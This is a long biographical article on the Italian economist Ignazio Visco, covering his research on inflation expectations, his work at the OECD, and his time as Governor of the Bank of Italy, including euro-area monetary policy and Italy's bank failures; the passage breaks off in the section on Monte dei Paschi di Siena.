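# Ignazio Visco: economist, OECD chief economist and Governor of the Bank of Italy

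## How did Visco rise from student to the board of the Bank of Italy?

Ignazio Visco, an Italian economist born in Naples in 1949, spent most of his career at the Bank of Italy and was its Governor from November 2011 to October 2023. Between 1997 and 2002 he worked in Paris as chief economist of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), which analyses the economies and policies of its mostly rich member countries. He is not the economist Vincenzo Visco, who was once Italy's finance minister.

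The Bank of Italy is the country's central bank. It helps set and carry out monetary policy for the euro area, supervises banks, and runs a large economic research department, where Visco built his reputation. Its top executive body is the Governing Board (Direttorio), made up of the Governor, the Director General and the Deputy Directors General.

### Rome and Philadelphia

Visco graduated in economics from the Sapienza University of Rome in 1971. His thesis adviser was Federico Caffè, a Keynesian who thought that an economy left to itself can get stuck with high unemployment and that governments should act to prevent it. Galli (2021), in *Federico Caffè. L'economia dal volto umano*, credits Caffè with more than 1,200 graduates and cites Visco and Mario Draghi, the future president of the European Central Bank, as examples of the public servants he trained.

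Decades later, Visco was still citing Caffè's advice to use knowledge "as a guide to action". In his Naples lecture *Modelli e metodi quantitativi per le decisioni di politica monetaria*, Visco (2016) argued that this requires a theory of how the economy works, checked against data by methods that are rigorous but not mechanical. Most of his later positions on economic models follow from his view that these methods should not be mechanical.

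In 1972 he won a Bank of Italy scholarship to study in the United States, and both Chicago and the University of Pennsylvania accepted him. In *Stefano Fenoaltea and the Bank of Italy*, Visco (2021) says he chose Pennsylvania for reasons including the weather, a Keynesian department rather than a monetarist one (monetarists put the money supply at the centre of economic policy), Lawrence Klein's econometrics and, above all, the encouragement of Fenoaltea, a young Italian economic historian who taught there. He took his MA in 1974 and finished his PhD in 1981. His official biographies date his entry to the Bank from 1972, but he says he started in its research department in 1974, after the coursework in Philadelphia.

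Klein did more than anyone to establish the econometric model, a system of equations that economists estimate from past data and use to forecast an economy or simulate a policy. Visco learned from him what to do when such a model fails. In *Quantitative methods for economic policy*, presented at a colloquium in Klein's honour, Visco (2014) gave the example of the 1973 oil shock. Klein's models could not capture the rise in production costs because they did not separate the imports that people consume from those that firms use in production. Oil prices had also barely moved in the past, so the data held almost no information about their effect. Klein added estimates from outside the models, and the forecast errors shrank considerably.

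Albert Ando, another Pennsylvania economist, gave Visco a view of how the short run and the long run fit together. Ando and Franco Modigliani assumed that prices pull an economy back towards full employment, but slowly enough that governments and central banks may need to help. They rejected both the view that prices adjust so well that everyone who wants work has it and the view that prices adjust so badly that economists can ignore them. Visco (2005), in *From theory to practice in macroeconomic models*, adopts Paul Samuelson's label for this position, "post-Keynesian eclecticism". He also notes that Ando and Modigliani doubted the hypothesis of rational expectations, under which people use all the information available to them and go wrong only by chance. Visco would spend years testing that hypothesis on Italian data.

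### Inflation and what people expect of it

He came back to an Italy where inflation went above 20 per cent twice in the 1970s. Part of the argument was about the *scala mobile* ("escalator"), which raised wages automatically with the cost of living. An agreement of early 1975 moved towards paying every worker the same cash sum for each point on the price index. If prices rise by 10 per cent and everyone gets an extra 45,000 lire a month, someone on 300,000 lire gets a 15 per cent rise and comes out ahead, while someone on 600,000 gets 7.5 per cent and falls behind. How far wages as a whole kept up with prices was therefore not obvious, and it changed as inflation sped up or slowed down.

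Visco and his colleague Renato Filosa calculated in 1977 that, other things equal, the system would in the long run make wages rise in full proportion to prices. The economist Luigi Spaventa objected that Italy was not heading for complete and permanent cover, since any pay rise from outside the scheme shrank the share of wages that the fixed sum protected. Visco (2014), in *Luigi Spaventa*, concedes that Spaventa was plainly right about the effect of those rises.

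Indexation responds to prices that have already risen. Expectations of future prices also matter, because a worker who expects higher prices may ask for higher pay, and a firm may raise its own prices in advance. Economists had mostly assumed that they could not observe expectations and had to infer them. *Price Expectations in Rising Inflation* (Visco, 1984) starts from the idea that one can ask people what they expect. The book came out three years after his doctorate and two years after the Eastern Economic Association gave him its Leontief award for the best dissertation in quantitative economics.

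His data came from the magazine *Mondo Economico*, which had polled Italian business people and economic experts twice a year since 1952 about wholesale and consumer prices. The answers were semi-quantitative, more precise than "up" or "down" but less precise than an exact figure. In such surveys people usually choose a band, and the researcher converts the bands into a number. The simplest way is to weight the midpoint of each band by the share of people who chose it. If a fifth of the panel expects a rise of 0 to 2 per cent, half expects 2 to 4 and the rest 4 to 6, expected inflation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5, or 3.2 per cent. This method is less reliable when inflation is high, because many answers then fall in a top band with no upper limit. Visco spent a good part of the book on such measurement problems before he tested anything.

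The tests concern forecast errors. If the panel expects 8 per cent and prices rise by 12, the error is 4 points. One error of that size proves little, since anyone can be surprised. Errors that keep falling on the same side are another matter, and economists look for them by fitting a line through the data:

actual inflation = a + b × expected inflation + random error

Expectations are unbiased if the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, so that people are right on average whether they expect a lot of inflation or a little. If a were 0 but b were 1.5, a forecast of 4 per cent would typically precede inflation of 6 per cent, and a forecast of 10 would precede 15. People would underestimate inflation, and by more the higher it went. Full rationality also requires that nothing the panel could have known at the time should help to predict its errors.

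Visco found the panel remarkably accurate. It anticipated all the major price changes, although it underestimated inflation several times after the first oil crisis, in 1973–74. The data rejected rational expectations over the whole period, though not for the years of mild but variable inflation before the oil crisis.

It is harder to say what went wrong in the 1970s. The other forecasting methods that Visco compared with the survey also fell short in those years, so the panel was not ignoring an easy way to do better. Visco (2023) returned to the result in *Inflation expectations and monetary policy in the euro area*, a lecture he gave as Governor, and suggested that such a large shock may have left people unsure which price rises would last. If so, the rejection may reflect the difficulty of learning in a new regime more than carelessness. The panel was also well informed, so its accuracy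 is weak evidence about households, who buy most of the goods and bargain for most of the wages.

He then asked how people form their expectations in the first place. The rule that fitted best had two parts: people correct for their last error, and they also expect inflation to drift back towards a normal rate. A simple version is:

new expectation = old expectation + c × (actual − old expectation) + d × (normal − actual)

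Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel expected inflation of 8 per cent and got 12, the normal rate is 5 per cent, c is 0.5 and d is 0.2. The error adds 2 points to the panel's expectation and the pull of the normal rate subtracts 1.4, so the new expectation is 8.6 per cent. Visco also found that this pull weakens when factories are working above their normal capacity. If d drops to 0.1, the new expectation is 9.3 per cent. The same burst of inflation can therefore affect expectations more in a boom than in a slump, which matters to a central bank. Uncertainty also changed how strongly people reacted to their errors.

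The Bank continued the magazine's work in 1999 by starting its own survey, at first with the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. By 2023 the Bank was surveying about 1,500 firms and asking them for actual figures.

### The quarterly model

During the 1980s Visco moved up through the Bank's economic departments. CVCE's *Short biography of Ignazio Visco* lists him as a division chief in the department for the economic outlook and monetary policy from 1981, deputy head of structural economic analysis from 1984, and its head from 1988. During these years the Bank built a new quarterly econometric model of the Italian economy. He and his colleagues presented their first work with it at a seminar in the summer of 1987, and in 1989 he published a description of its structure with Giampaolo Galli and Daniele Terlizzese.

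The Bank's model took over significant parts of the theory behind the model that Ando and Modigliani had built for the US Federal Reserve. Both economists advised the Bank at different times. Gaiotti and Nicoletti-Altimari explain in *Expectations and monetary policy transmission* that in the long run the Bank's model behaves like a textbook growing economy in which markets balance. In the short run, wages and prices move slowly, people revise their plans when their expectations turn out wrong, and firms can choose how many workers to combine with a machine only before they buy it.

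One of the model's first uses was to study why Italian inflation was not falling faster, which worried the Bank. Inflation was slow to fall even though oil prices had collapsed in 1986, money was fairly tight, and the lira was in the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which kept European currencies within set bands of one another. Inflation dipped below 5 per cent in 1986 but was back at 6.5 per cent by 1990. Using the model, Daniela Gressani, Luigi Guiso and Visco concluded in 1987 that inflation was again coming partly from inside the economy, because firms, starting with those in private services, were widening the margin between their costs and their prices. They thought the government's announced inflation targets had done little to bring inflation down, though they had probably helped to stop new pressures from building up.

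The English version of that work, *Disinflation in Italy* (Gressani, Guiso and Visco, 1988), also gave an account of how monetary policy affected prices. As Gaiotti and Nicoletti-Altimari summarise it, the main route was the exchange rate. A firm lira held down domestic prices, and the authorities set interest rates to keep that exchange rate compatible with the balance of foreign trade and payments. This account depended to some extent on money not being able to move freely across the border.

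By then the approach was out of fashion in universities. Robert Lucas and other "new classical" economists complained that such models contained too many numbers with no basis in individual choice, and Christopher Sims proposed dropping most of the theory and forecasting from statistical patterns in the data. In *Politica economica ed econometria*, written after the fall of the Berlin Wall, Visco replied that neither alternative is of much use to someone who has to decide policy. The new classical models, he argued, gain their rigour by assuming that all consumers have the same tastes and all firms the same techniques. Sims's method works well for short-term forecasts as long as nothing fundamental changes, but it gives economists no way to use what they know about an oil crisis or a new law. Visco granted that many structural models were arbitrary in places or inconsistent, but pointed out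 that policymakers still used them, which he called the market's answer. That argument is not very strong, since institutions can go on using a tool out of habit. His point about outside knowledge is better, and the Bank later had occasion to test it.

### Head of research and the lira crisis

Visco ran the Research Department from 1990 to 1997. Italy's inflation was still above its neighbours', which made Italian goods more expensive abroad each year because the lira could not fall inside the ERM to compensate. In December 1991 he and Fabrizio Barca presented a paper on the services sheltered from competition, which they thought were to blame for the inflation. Pay rises won in industries with fast-growing productivity spread to services, where productivity grew slowly. Service firms could pass the cost on to their customers because they faced few competitors.

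The public debt was the other weakness. The Bank did not publish forecasts regularly until 2007, but in May 1992 it took the unusual step of publishing simulations from its quarterly model. These showed how different budget policies would affect the public finances, and did not predict a run on the currency. In June Visco and his colleagues reviewed them with a small group of leading Italian economists. In July Giuliano Amato's government began a new round of agreements with unions and employers, and the *scala mobile* ended that year. In September investors sold the lira heavily and Italy left the ERM.

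The crisis also made the account of monetary policy Visco had helped to write four years earlier out of date. Italy had finished lifting its capital controls by 1990, so the condition about restricted money flows no longer held, and after September 1992 there was no official exchange rate to defend. The Bank's modellers had until then taken the exchange rate as given, but now they had to explain it. Gaiotti and Nicoletti-Altimari did so using the expectations reported by the *Mondo Economico* panel, the same kind of evidence Visco had used for prices. They found that when the lira missed the panel's forecast, the panel adjusted its next forecast by more than three quarters of the error. They also estimated that greater volatility after the exit raised the extra return investors wanted for holding lire by about 3 percentage points.

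Inflation fell in the following years. In *La désinflation en Italie de 1980 à 1997*, Visco (2024) considers the roles of central bank autonomy, agreements on incomes, and control of the budget, which he describes as long delayed.

### Paris and back

In 1997 Visco moved to the OECD as chief economist and director of its Economics Department. The department forecasts growth, inflation and unemployment, publishes the results twice a year in the *OECD Economic Outlook*, and writes regular surveys of each member's economy. Its chief economist compares countries and tries to persuade their governments, since the OECD cannot set interest rates or pass budgets itself. This is rather different from advising a central bank governor, who can act on the advice quickly.

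He continued to write about the Bank's model. In *Are Model-Based Inflation Forecasts Used in Monetary Policymaking*, Siviero, Terlizzese and Visco (1999) drew on the Bank's experience to describe what a model is useful for when everyone knows that it is incomplete, that statisticians will revise the data, and that the equations may shift. They concluded that policymakers have to keep reassessing the model as new data arrive.

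Visco left the OECD in 2002 and became the Bank of Italy's central manager for international affairs in 2004. He also chaired a working group on ageing and pensions for the Group of Ten, a forum of large industrial economies. The working group's report, *Ageing and Pension System Reform*, came out in 2005. In March 2006 he took charge of economic research, and in January 2007 he joined the Governing Board as a Deputy Director General, with Draghi as Governor. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Ignazio Visco*, in 2009 and 2010 he chaired the international relations committee of the European System of Central Banks, which links the European Central Bank with the national central banks.

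The global financial crisis began in the year he joined the board. According to *Lessons Learned*, a Yale University summary of an interview with him, Italy's banks suffered somewhat less at first than those of other countries because they had little exposure to mortgages. But the Bank's forecasts of Italian growth became less accurate, as Visco showed in his Naples lecture. From 1999 to 2007 they missed by a few tenths of a percentage point for the current year and by less than one point for the next. From 2008 to 2012 they missed by an average of about half a point for the current year and more than two points for the next.

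The errors would have been larger if the Bank had run the model without adjusting it. Its equations did not represent banks' refusal to lend well, so after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the staff built a small separate model of the credit market using banks' answers to a quarterly lending survey, and added its results to the investment equation. Visco reported that this cut the average error in the growth forecasts by 0.3 percentage points in both the 2008–09 and 2011–12 recessions. Better information about foreign demand would have reduced it by another 0.1 or 0.2 points. The adjustment applied Klein's 1973 remedy to credit, but most of the two-point miss remained.

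Visco was still a Deputy Director General in the autumn of 2011, when Draghi left the governorship for the European Central Bank.

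## What part did he play in euro-area monetary policy as Governor?

### The appointment

Silvio Berlusconi's government took four months to choose Draghi's successor, while Italy's borrowing costs were rising. *Berlusconi's Bank Choice Risks France Tensions* (Totaro, 2011) describes three rivals for the job. Fabrizio Saccomanni, the Bank's Director General, was Draghi's candidate and, at first, Berlusconi's. Giulio Tremonti, the finance minister, preferred Vittorio Grilli, the Director General of the Treasury. Umberto Bossi, whose Northern League kept Berlusconi in power, also preferred Grilli and said he liked him because he was from Milan. The third rival, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, sat on the executive board of the European Central Bank (ECB). The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had supported Draghi for the ECB on condition that Bini Smaghi left the board to make room for a Frenchman, and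 the governorship would have given Bini Smaghi another post.

On 20 October 2011 Berlusconi named Visco instead, after changing his mind twice in 24 hours, according to Atkins and Dinmore (2011). The press treated Visco as an outsider because he was only number three at the Bank and Berlusconi had not mentioned him as a candidate. But he suited most of the people who could block the other candidates. President Giorgio Napolitano, who had the final say, wanted someone from inside the Bank. Draghi knew Visco well, and Tremonti had at least kept Saccomanni out. The opposition also approved, FIRSTonline reported in *Bank of Italy surprise*. The appointment still left Sarkozy without a free seat. Visco's views on interest rates seem to have played little part in the choice.

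As Governor, Visco sat on the ECB Governing Council, which sets monetary policy for the euro area. Its members are the ECB's executive board and the governors of the national central banks, 26 people by 2023. A governor cannot set a separate interest rate for his own country, but he can argue in the meetings, present his staff's research and vote, although since 2015 the governors have taken turns voting. He can also speak in public, which can move markets. His central bank carries out the Council's decisions at home. The ECB does not publish how each member votes, so the evidence for Visco's positions comes mostly from his speeches and interviews.

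### The spread and the fear of a break-up

In the week of his nomination Italy was paying about 6 per cent on ten-year bonds. The spread, the gap between the interest rates on Italian and German ten-year government bonds, was the usual measure of the strain on Italy. It was under 2 percentage points in the first half of 2011, reached 5.5 at the end of that year and, after falling, went above 5 again in July 2012. On €10 billion of new ten-year bonds, a spread of 5.5 points costs Italy €550 million a year more than Germany would pay, and the Italian Treasury was borrowing about €400 billion a year. Italian firms were paying about the same interest on new loans as German firms in the summer of 2011, but by December they were paying a percentage point more.

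Visco (2014) said in *The exit from the sovereign debt crisis* that, by the Bank's estimates, Italy's own weaknesses explained less than half of the spread in 2012. The rest came from fear that the euro would break up. A lender who thinks Italy may repay him in a new, weaker lira wants extra interest, even if he is sure it will repay. Italy could cut its deficit and reform its economy, but it could not remove that fear by itself.

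In August 2012 the Council announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a promise to buy a troubled country's bonds from investors without limits on time or quantity. The country first had to accept budget and reform conditions under a European rescue fund programme. By March 2014 the spread had fallen below 2 points, although the ECB had bought no bonds under this promise.

Germany's constitutional court objected that the ECB had taken on a job that belongs to governments. It also thought the purchases would amount to printing money to finance deficits, and could move resources between countries without a treaty providing for it. Visco replied that the ECB wanted to remove only the part of the spread that was unrelated to a country's own finances, and that any redistribution was a smaller risk than doing without the promise.

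His reply depends on separating the two parts of the spread, which is difficult. Visco himself said that doubts about national debts and fears for the euro reinforced each other. A promise to buy bonds also makes default less likely, because it lowers the interest a government has to pay. The fall in the spread is therefore good evidence that the promise worked, but weaker evidence for the exact split, which was an estimate by the central bank of a country that benefited.

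He never thought the ECB could do this alone. He called the euro "a currency without a State". Countries in trouble were cutting their budgets in a recession, and the euro area had no common budget to support demand. He wanted one, along with a banking union, in which the member countries jointly supervise banks and deal with those that fail. The banking union was meant to stop weak governments and weak banks from making each other weaker. The 2014 agreement provided for a €55 billion fund, which the banks would pay into over eight years. In *Monetary policy and the return of inflation*, Visco (2023) still listed decentralised budgets and delays to the banking union among the reasons why the euro area's financial markets could split along national lines.

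### Low inflation and the purchases of 2015

By the end of 2014 the problem was that inflation was too low. The ECB wanted it below but close to 2 per cent, and in January 2015 consumer prices in the euro area were 0.6 per cent lower than a year before. Visco (2015), in *Economic developments in the euro area and Italy, monetary policy, credit*, was more concerned about expectations. Contracts that investors use to insure against inflation implied that they expected inflation of only 0.7 per cent a year over the next five years.

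This matters because of the real interest rate:

real interest rate = nominal interest rate − expected inflation

Suppose a firm can borrow at 3 per cent. If it expects prices to rise by 2 per cent a year, its real interest rate is 1 per cent, because it will repay the loan with money that buys less. If it expects prices to rise by only 0.7 per cent, the real rate is 2.3 per cent, even though the bank still charges 3 per cent, and some investments are no longer worth making. A central bank would normally cut its own rate to offset this, but the ECB's was already about zero. Monetary policy then tightens by itself as expectations fall. If firms respond by investing less, demand weakens and inflation may fall further.

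In his speeches of 2014 and 2015, Visco warned about falling inflation expectations but did not mention his early research. He connected the two in his Rome lecture of March 2023, when he explained that spending depends on the real interest rate and then cited his 1984 book. That book was about rising inflation, so it relates to his later warnings more through its subject than its results.

On 22 January 2015 the Council decided by a large majority to buy €60 billion of bonds a month, now including government bonds, from March 2015 to September 2016, or €1,140 billion in all. Buying bonds raises their price and so lowers long-term interest rates, which the ECB could still influence. The Bank of Italy was to buy about €130 billion of Italian government bonds. Some critics thought this came close to creating money to finance governments. Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's central bank,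 publicly criticised the decision the next day, according to European Sources Online. Visco considered bond purchases an ordinary tool that Europe had not used for a long time.

He did not get his way on who would bear the losses. The euro area's central banks usually share losses from their lending operations in proportion to the capital each country has paid into the ECB, and Money and Banking's *ECB paddles both ways in the Rubicon* notes that they shared losses this way after Lehman Brothers failed. This time the Council limited the sharing. According to Wolff's *The ECB has fired its bazooka*, the central banks would share losses on only €20 of every €100 in additional purchases, made up of €12 of bonds from European institutions and €8 that the ECB held itself. Each national central bank carried the risk on its part of the other €80.

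Visco had argued against this beforehand. *Italy's central bank chief urges further easing of monetary policy* (2015) summarises an interview in which he warned that financial conditions in Europe would drift further apart if each central bank bought bonds at its own risk. After the decision he said that equal sharing would have suited a single monetary policy better. He explained that his colleagues had objected because losses on one country's bonds might fall on the others without approval from the bodies entitled to decide on such transfers. That is a serious objection, since no parliament had voted to cover Italy's debts. But keeping losses separate also reminds investors that a country might fail on its own, the fear the Council had tried to remove in 2012.

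Visco expected the programme to bring inflation close to the ECB's goal towards the end of 2016 and to add more than 1 percentage point to Italian GDP over two years. But inflation stayed low for most of the decade. It might have been even lower without the purchases, but he was too optimistic about how quickly they would work.

### March 2020

The spread widened again with the pandemic. On 12 March 2020 Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor at the ECB, said that the bank was "not here to close the spreads", and Italian bond yields jumped by the most on record. Visco went on television the next day. Bloomberg's *Italy's monetary chief hits back on market turmoil engulfing ECB* reports that he blamed a communication problem and pointed to the €120 billion of extra purchases that the Council had just agreed for the year. He said the central banks could make these purchases early and concentrate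 them on particular countries.

The second part was more important. Under the 2015 programme, purchases had followed each country's share of the ECB's capital, and Visco was now telling investors that Italy could get more than its share when it needed it. He argued, as in 2012, that frightened investors were moving their money to safer countries, so interest rates were rising in some places and falling in others for no fundamental reason. Lagarde's remark, by contrast, implied that governments' borrowing costs were not the ECB's responsibility.

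The spread began to narrow after the interview, but the calm did not last. According to ING's *ECB Lagarde's whatever it takes* (2020), the Bank of Italy was reportedly buying more bonds on 18 March to bring Italian yields down. That night the Council announced another €750 billion of purchases. It also hinted that it would relax its limits on buying a single government's bonds, as OMFIF, a think tank on central banking, reported in *Lagarde's 'whatever it takes' moment* (2020). By 23 March the spread was under 2 points again. Visco's interview probably gave brief relief, and the Council's purchase programme was the main reason the spread narrowed.

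### Inflation and the argument over rates

Euro-area inflation rose from below 2 per cent in June 2021 to 10.6 per cent in October 2022. The price of natural gas in Europe rose from just over €10 per megawatt hour in early 2020 to a peak of €350 in summer 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Visco attributed about 60 per cent of inflation in 2022 to energy.

At first Visco favoured patience. In December 2021 he wrote in *Pandemia, inflazione e politica monetaria* that a central bank's response to inflation is never automatic, because it depends on the cause. More expensive gas works like a tax that the euro area pays to foreign suppliers. Raising wages and prices at home cannot recover the money, and if everyone tries, inflation lasts longer. In *Crisi energetica, inflazione e politica monetaria* (2022), he recalled his earlier view that a central bank could leave such a shock alone if people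 absorbed the tax without passing it on. The central bank could not count on people doing so. From July 2022 to September 2023 the Council raised rates ten times, taking the deposit rate, which banks earn on money they keep at the central bank, from −0.5 to 4 per cent.

Visco supported the rate rises but objected to promising more of them. In March 2023 Robert Holzmann, the Austrian governor, called for four more rises of half a point each, which would have taken the rate to 4.5 per cent. Joachim Nagel of Germany and Klaas Knot of the Netherlands were also discussing large rises beyond that month's. In Rome, Visco departed from his prepared text to say that the Council had agreed to decide rates meeting by meeting. "I don't appreciate comments by my colleagues regarding future and prolonged increases," he said (Jones, 2023). In London six weeks later, he said that some colleagues would rather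 err on the side of doing too much, and added, "I think this is wrong" (Jones and Koranyi, 2023).

He made his fullest case for moving gradually in a lecture at Warwick in February 2023. He began with the economist William Brainard's principle that a central bank unsure of the effects of its actions should act more cautiously. Larger moves make the outcome less certain. If, to use invented numbers, a one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by between 0.2 and 0.8 points, a four-point rise lowers it by between 0.8 and 3.2 points.

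Interest rates also take a long time to work, and Visco thought much of their effect was still to come. Annualised three-month growth in lending to firms had dropped from almost 13 per cent in August 2022 to −1.3 per cent in January 2023. Heavily indebted firms and governments could suffer disproportionately if real rates rose too far. Markets already expected inflation to be only 2.4 per cent in a year's time. He wanted the Council to give equal weight to the risks of doing too much and too little, and governments, unions and employers to help by keeping deficits, wages and profit margins under control.

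Those who wanted to raise rates faster thought that doing too little was the greater risk. Holzmann said the danger of tightening too much was "dwarfed" by that of doing too little, BNN Bloomberg reported in *ECB must show its teeth to reach inflation goal, Holzmann says*. Inflation excluding energy and food had climbed to 5.6 per cent by February 2023, and Nagel and Knot worried about wage demands in their countries. If people came to expect high inflation, the ECB would need even higher rates later. In June Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, told the Council to "err on the side of doing too much", according to Reuters. Mario Monti, a former Italian prime minister, thought central banks had lost credibility by missing the start of the inflation. He told Bloomberg in *ECB's Loss of Credibility Means It Now Can't Relent, Monti Says* (2023) that the ECB could not risk looking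 weak.

Much of this disagreement is about how long inflation lasts once it starts, and here Visco did use his early research. At Warwick he recalled finding that Italian wages had quickly caught up with inflation that workers had not foreseen, which kept the spiral going. He thought a repeat very unlikely, since automatic indexation had mostly gone and Italy, now in the euro, no longer faced the falls in the lira that had made imports more expensive. That May he published a book on the same comparison, *Inflazione e politica monetaria* (Visco, 2023). In it he reviews the Italian debate about inflation from 1973 to 1992, partly through his own old essays and unpublished documents, and considers which of its lessons still hold.

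A year later he put the point more precisely. Visco (2024), in *The rise and fall of inflation. New lessons for monetary policy?*, considers an economy in which wages and prices eventually respond in full to each other. A single shock then raises inflation for good, unless policy or something else brings it down:

permanent rise in inflation = size of the shock ÷ average lag

The average lag is the time that past inflation takes to feed into present inflation. After a shock of 6 points, inflation ends up 1 point higher if the average lag is six quarters, and 2 points higher if it is three. Later research found that firms had changed their prices more often during the surge, which shortens the lag. Visco accepted that a shorter lag calls for a strong and rapid response. This brings him closer to Schnabel than he sounded in 2023, although he had already said at Warwick that Brainard's principle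 may fail when inflation is persistent.

The deposit rate was 3 per cent when he gave his warning in London. The Council then raised it to 4 per cent, short of Holzmann's 4.5. Inflation fell to 2.6 per cent by May 2024 and was close to 2 per cent that December. That month, *Aspettative, inflazione e sfide per la politica monetaria* (Visco 2024) described the last rise as insurance. By mid-2024 the euro area had slowed but had not gone into recession, so the damage was smaller than his warnings suggested. The wage-price spiral that the others feared did not come either, but nobody can tell whether lower rates would have been enough to prevent it. Gas prices also fell steeply. In ECB models, monetary policy lowers inflation by up to 2 points between 2022 and 2026, and growth by about as much.

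In London Visco admitted that central banks had been wrong to think the rise in energy prices temporary, but he denied that they had been late to start tightening, as OMFIF reported in *Ignazio Visco warns euro area against going too far with tightening* (2023). At the end of 2021 gas futures implied a fall in the price from about €100 to well below €50 by the next summer. Energy prices accounted for 70 per cent of the Bank's error in forecasting Italian inflation for 2022. Visco doubted that starting to tighten six months earlier would have lowered peak inflation much.

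Sorrentino, in *A New Phase for the ECB*, considers the delay excessive, because the ECB had studied for years how energy shocks affect prices. The low real interest rate also counts against Visco. Rising inflation expectations had pushed the one-year real rate down to about −4 per cent by the end of 2021, so policy was very loose just as inflation was taking off. Visco conceded that the Council had tied itself by promising to stop buying bonds before it raised rates, and defended keeping the promise for the sake of credibility.

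## How did he handle Italy's failing banks, and why was his second term contested?

Visco drew more criticism at home for his supervision of banks than for anything he said about interest rates. Seven Italian banks failed or needed rescuing while he was Governor, many small savers lost money, and in 2017 the main governing party tried to stop his reappointment.

### Two recessions and seven banks

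Italy's output fell by 9 per cent between 2007 and 2013, and investment by almost 30 per cent. The debt crisis came between the two recessions of those years and made it harder for banks to borrow. Visco (2016) told Parliament that the banks responded by lending less and charging more, which held back the economy for over three years.

Many firms and families could not repay their loans. Bad loans rose from 13.5 per cent of bank lending in 2012 to 18.1 per cent in 2015, when they peaked at €360 billion. By December 2017 they were down to 14.3 per cent, counting sales the banks had already arranged. Italy's slow courts made the problem worse. Visco estimated that the share of the worst loans would have been half as high if Italian banks had been able to recover their money as quickly as banks in other large countries.

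Visco put most of the blame for the banks' troubles on the economy. His testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, *Le crisi bancarie e l'azione della Vigilanza* (Visco, 2017), cited research by the Bank that attributed 90 per cent of the new bad loans to the recession. But that figure covers all Italian banks, most of which survived without a rescue. The seven that failed or needed a rescue held about a tenth of the system's assets in 2007.

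The inquiry's report, the Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta sul sistema bancario e finanziario's *Relazione conclusiva* (2018), attributes the banks' troubles primarily to management. At all seven banks, weak boards failed to control executives who expanded fast and lent carelessly, and the recession then multiplied the losses. Visco did not really dispute this. He said that even these banks could have got through in an orderly way if their managers had not been imprudent and, in many cases, broken the law.

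In 2012 Spain used a European loan to set up a "bad bank", a company that takes over banks' bad loans. Italy did not. Visco said that a similar scheme had seemed neither justified nor possible at the time, partly because the economy was expected to do much better than it did. The Bank's large forecasting errors in those years may also have harmed its handling of the banks. He later asked for a bad bank several times, but the European Commission did not agree to one that satisfied Italy.

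The Bank of Italy supervised all seven banks until November 2014, when the ECB took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks, including three of the seven. The ECB supervises these with the help of national supervisors, while the Bank of Italy still directly supervises the smaller ones under European guidelines.

### Who loses when a bank fails

In a bail-in, a failing bank's shareholders and creditors bear its losses before anyone uses public money. Suppose that a bank has €100 million of assets and loses €12 million on bad loans. Its funding might change like this:

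| Source of the bank's money | Before (€ million) | After (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 6 | 0 |
| Subordinated bonds | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary bonds | 15 | 7, plus 6 in new shares |
| Deposits above €100,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Protected deposits | 60 | 60 |

The shareholders lose their €6 million first. The holders of subordinated bonds lose money next. These bonds usually pay more interest because they take losses before other bonds. The ordinary bondholders lose the last €2 million. The bank then has no capital left, so the authorities turn another €6 million of ordinary bonds into new shares. If the bank had lost €30 million, deposits above €100,000 would also have lost €5 million.

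A milder version, called burden sharing, stops after the subordinated bonds. In this example, a government or a fund would have to provide the remaining €2 million and the new capital. The Commission has required burden sharing for state aid to banks since mid-2013, and full bail-in became compulsory in January 2016. Italy did not apply full bail-in to any of the seven banks.

### The four small banks

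Banca Marche, Banca Etruria and the savings banks of Ferrara and Chieti together held about 1 per cent of Italian deposits. The Bank of Italy inspected them 18 times. Articolo 1 MDP (2018), a left-wing party's account of the inquiry, mentions a chief executive who was lending to his own wife. Between May 2013 and February 2015, the Bank put all four under special administrators, who could not find buyers.

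Italy wanted its deposit guarantee fund to help the four banks, but the Commission objected that this would be state aid. On 22 November 2015, weeks before full bail-in became compulsory, the authorities separated the banks' healthy business from their worst loans. The Commission insisted on valuing those loans at only 17.7 per cent of what borrowers owed, which increased the loss that had to be covered. A national fund, financed by the other banks, provided €3.6 billion in cash and €400 million in guarantees. Two larger banks, UBI and BPER, bought the healthy parts in 2017.

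Shareholders and holders of subordinated bonds lost their investments. The four banks had sold many of these bonds to ordinary customers, some of whom later received partial compensation. Visco argued that liquidation would have been worse, because everyone except the protected depositors would have faced losses.

### The two Veneto banks

Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca were larger. Neither was listed on the stock exchange, so each bank's management in effect set its share price. Vicenza held its price at €62.50 for years, although its profits did not justify it.

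Both banks also lent customers money to buy the banks' own shares, in deals known as *operazioni baciate* ("kissed transactions"). If a customer borrows €10,000 from a bank and spends it on the bank's new shares, the bank appears to have €10,000 more capital, but no new money has come in. If the shares become worthless, the customer may be unable to repay the loan. Italian law allows such loans if the shareholders approve them and the bank does not count the shares as capital, but both banks counted them. Supervisors eventually found €1.1 billion of these loans at Vicenza and €356 million at Veneto Banca.

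When the banks became ordinary companies, Vicenza's share price fell from €48 to €6.30 and Veneto Banca's from €30.50 to €7.30. They then tried and failed to sell new shares at 10 cents. Atlante, a rescue fund financed mostly by other banks and financial institutions, bought almost all of both banks in 2016, but customers withdrew another €6.4 billion in the first half of 2017.

In June 2017 the government wound up the two banks under Italian law. Intesa Sanpaolo, a much larger bank, took over their sound business, and the state provided €4.8 billion in cash and €12 billion in guarantees. Shareholders and subordinated bondholders bore losses, while depositors and ordinary bondholders did not. According to Articolo 1 MDP, without public support, 100,000 firms and 200,000 families would have had to repay their loans immediately.

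### Monte dei Paschi di Siena

Monte dei Paschi di Siena (MPS) was Italy's third-largest bank. In November 2007, when Draghi was Governor, it decided to buy a rival, Antonveneta, for about €9 billion without examining its books. The Bank of Italy authorised the purchase. The inquiry reported that MPS counted €1 billion from JP Morgan as capital while hiding agreements that made the money more like debt.

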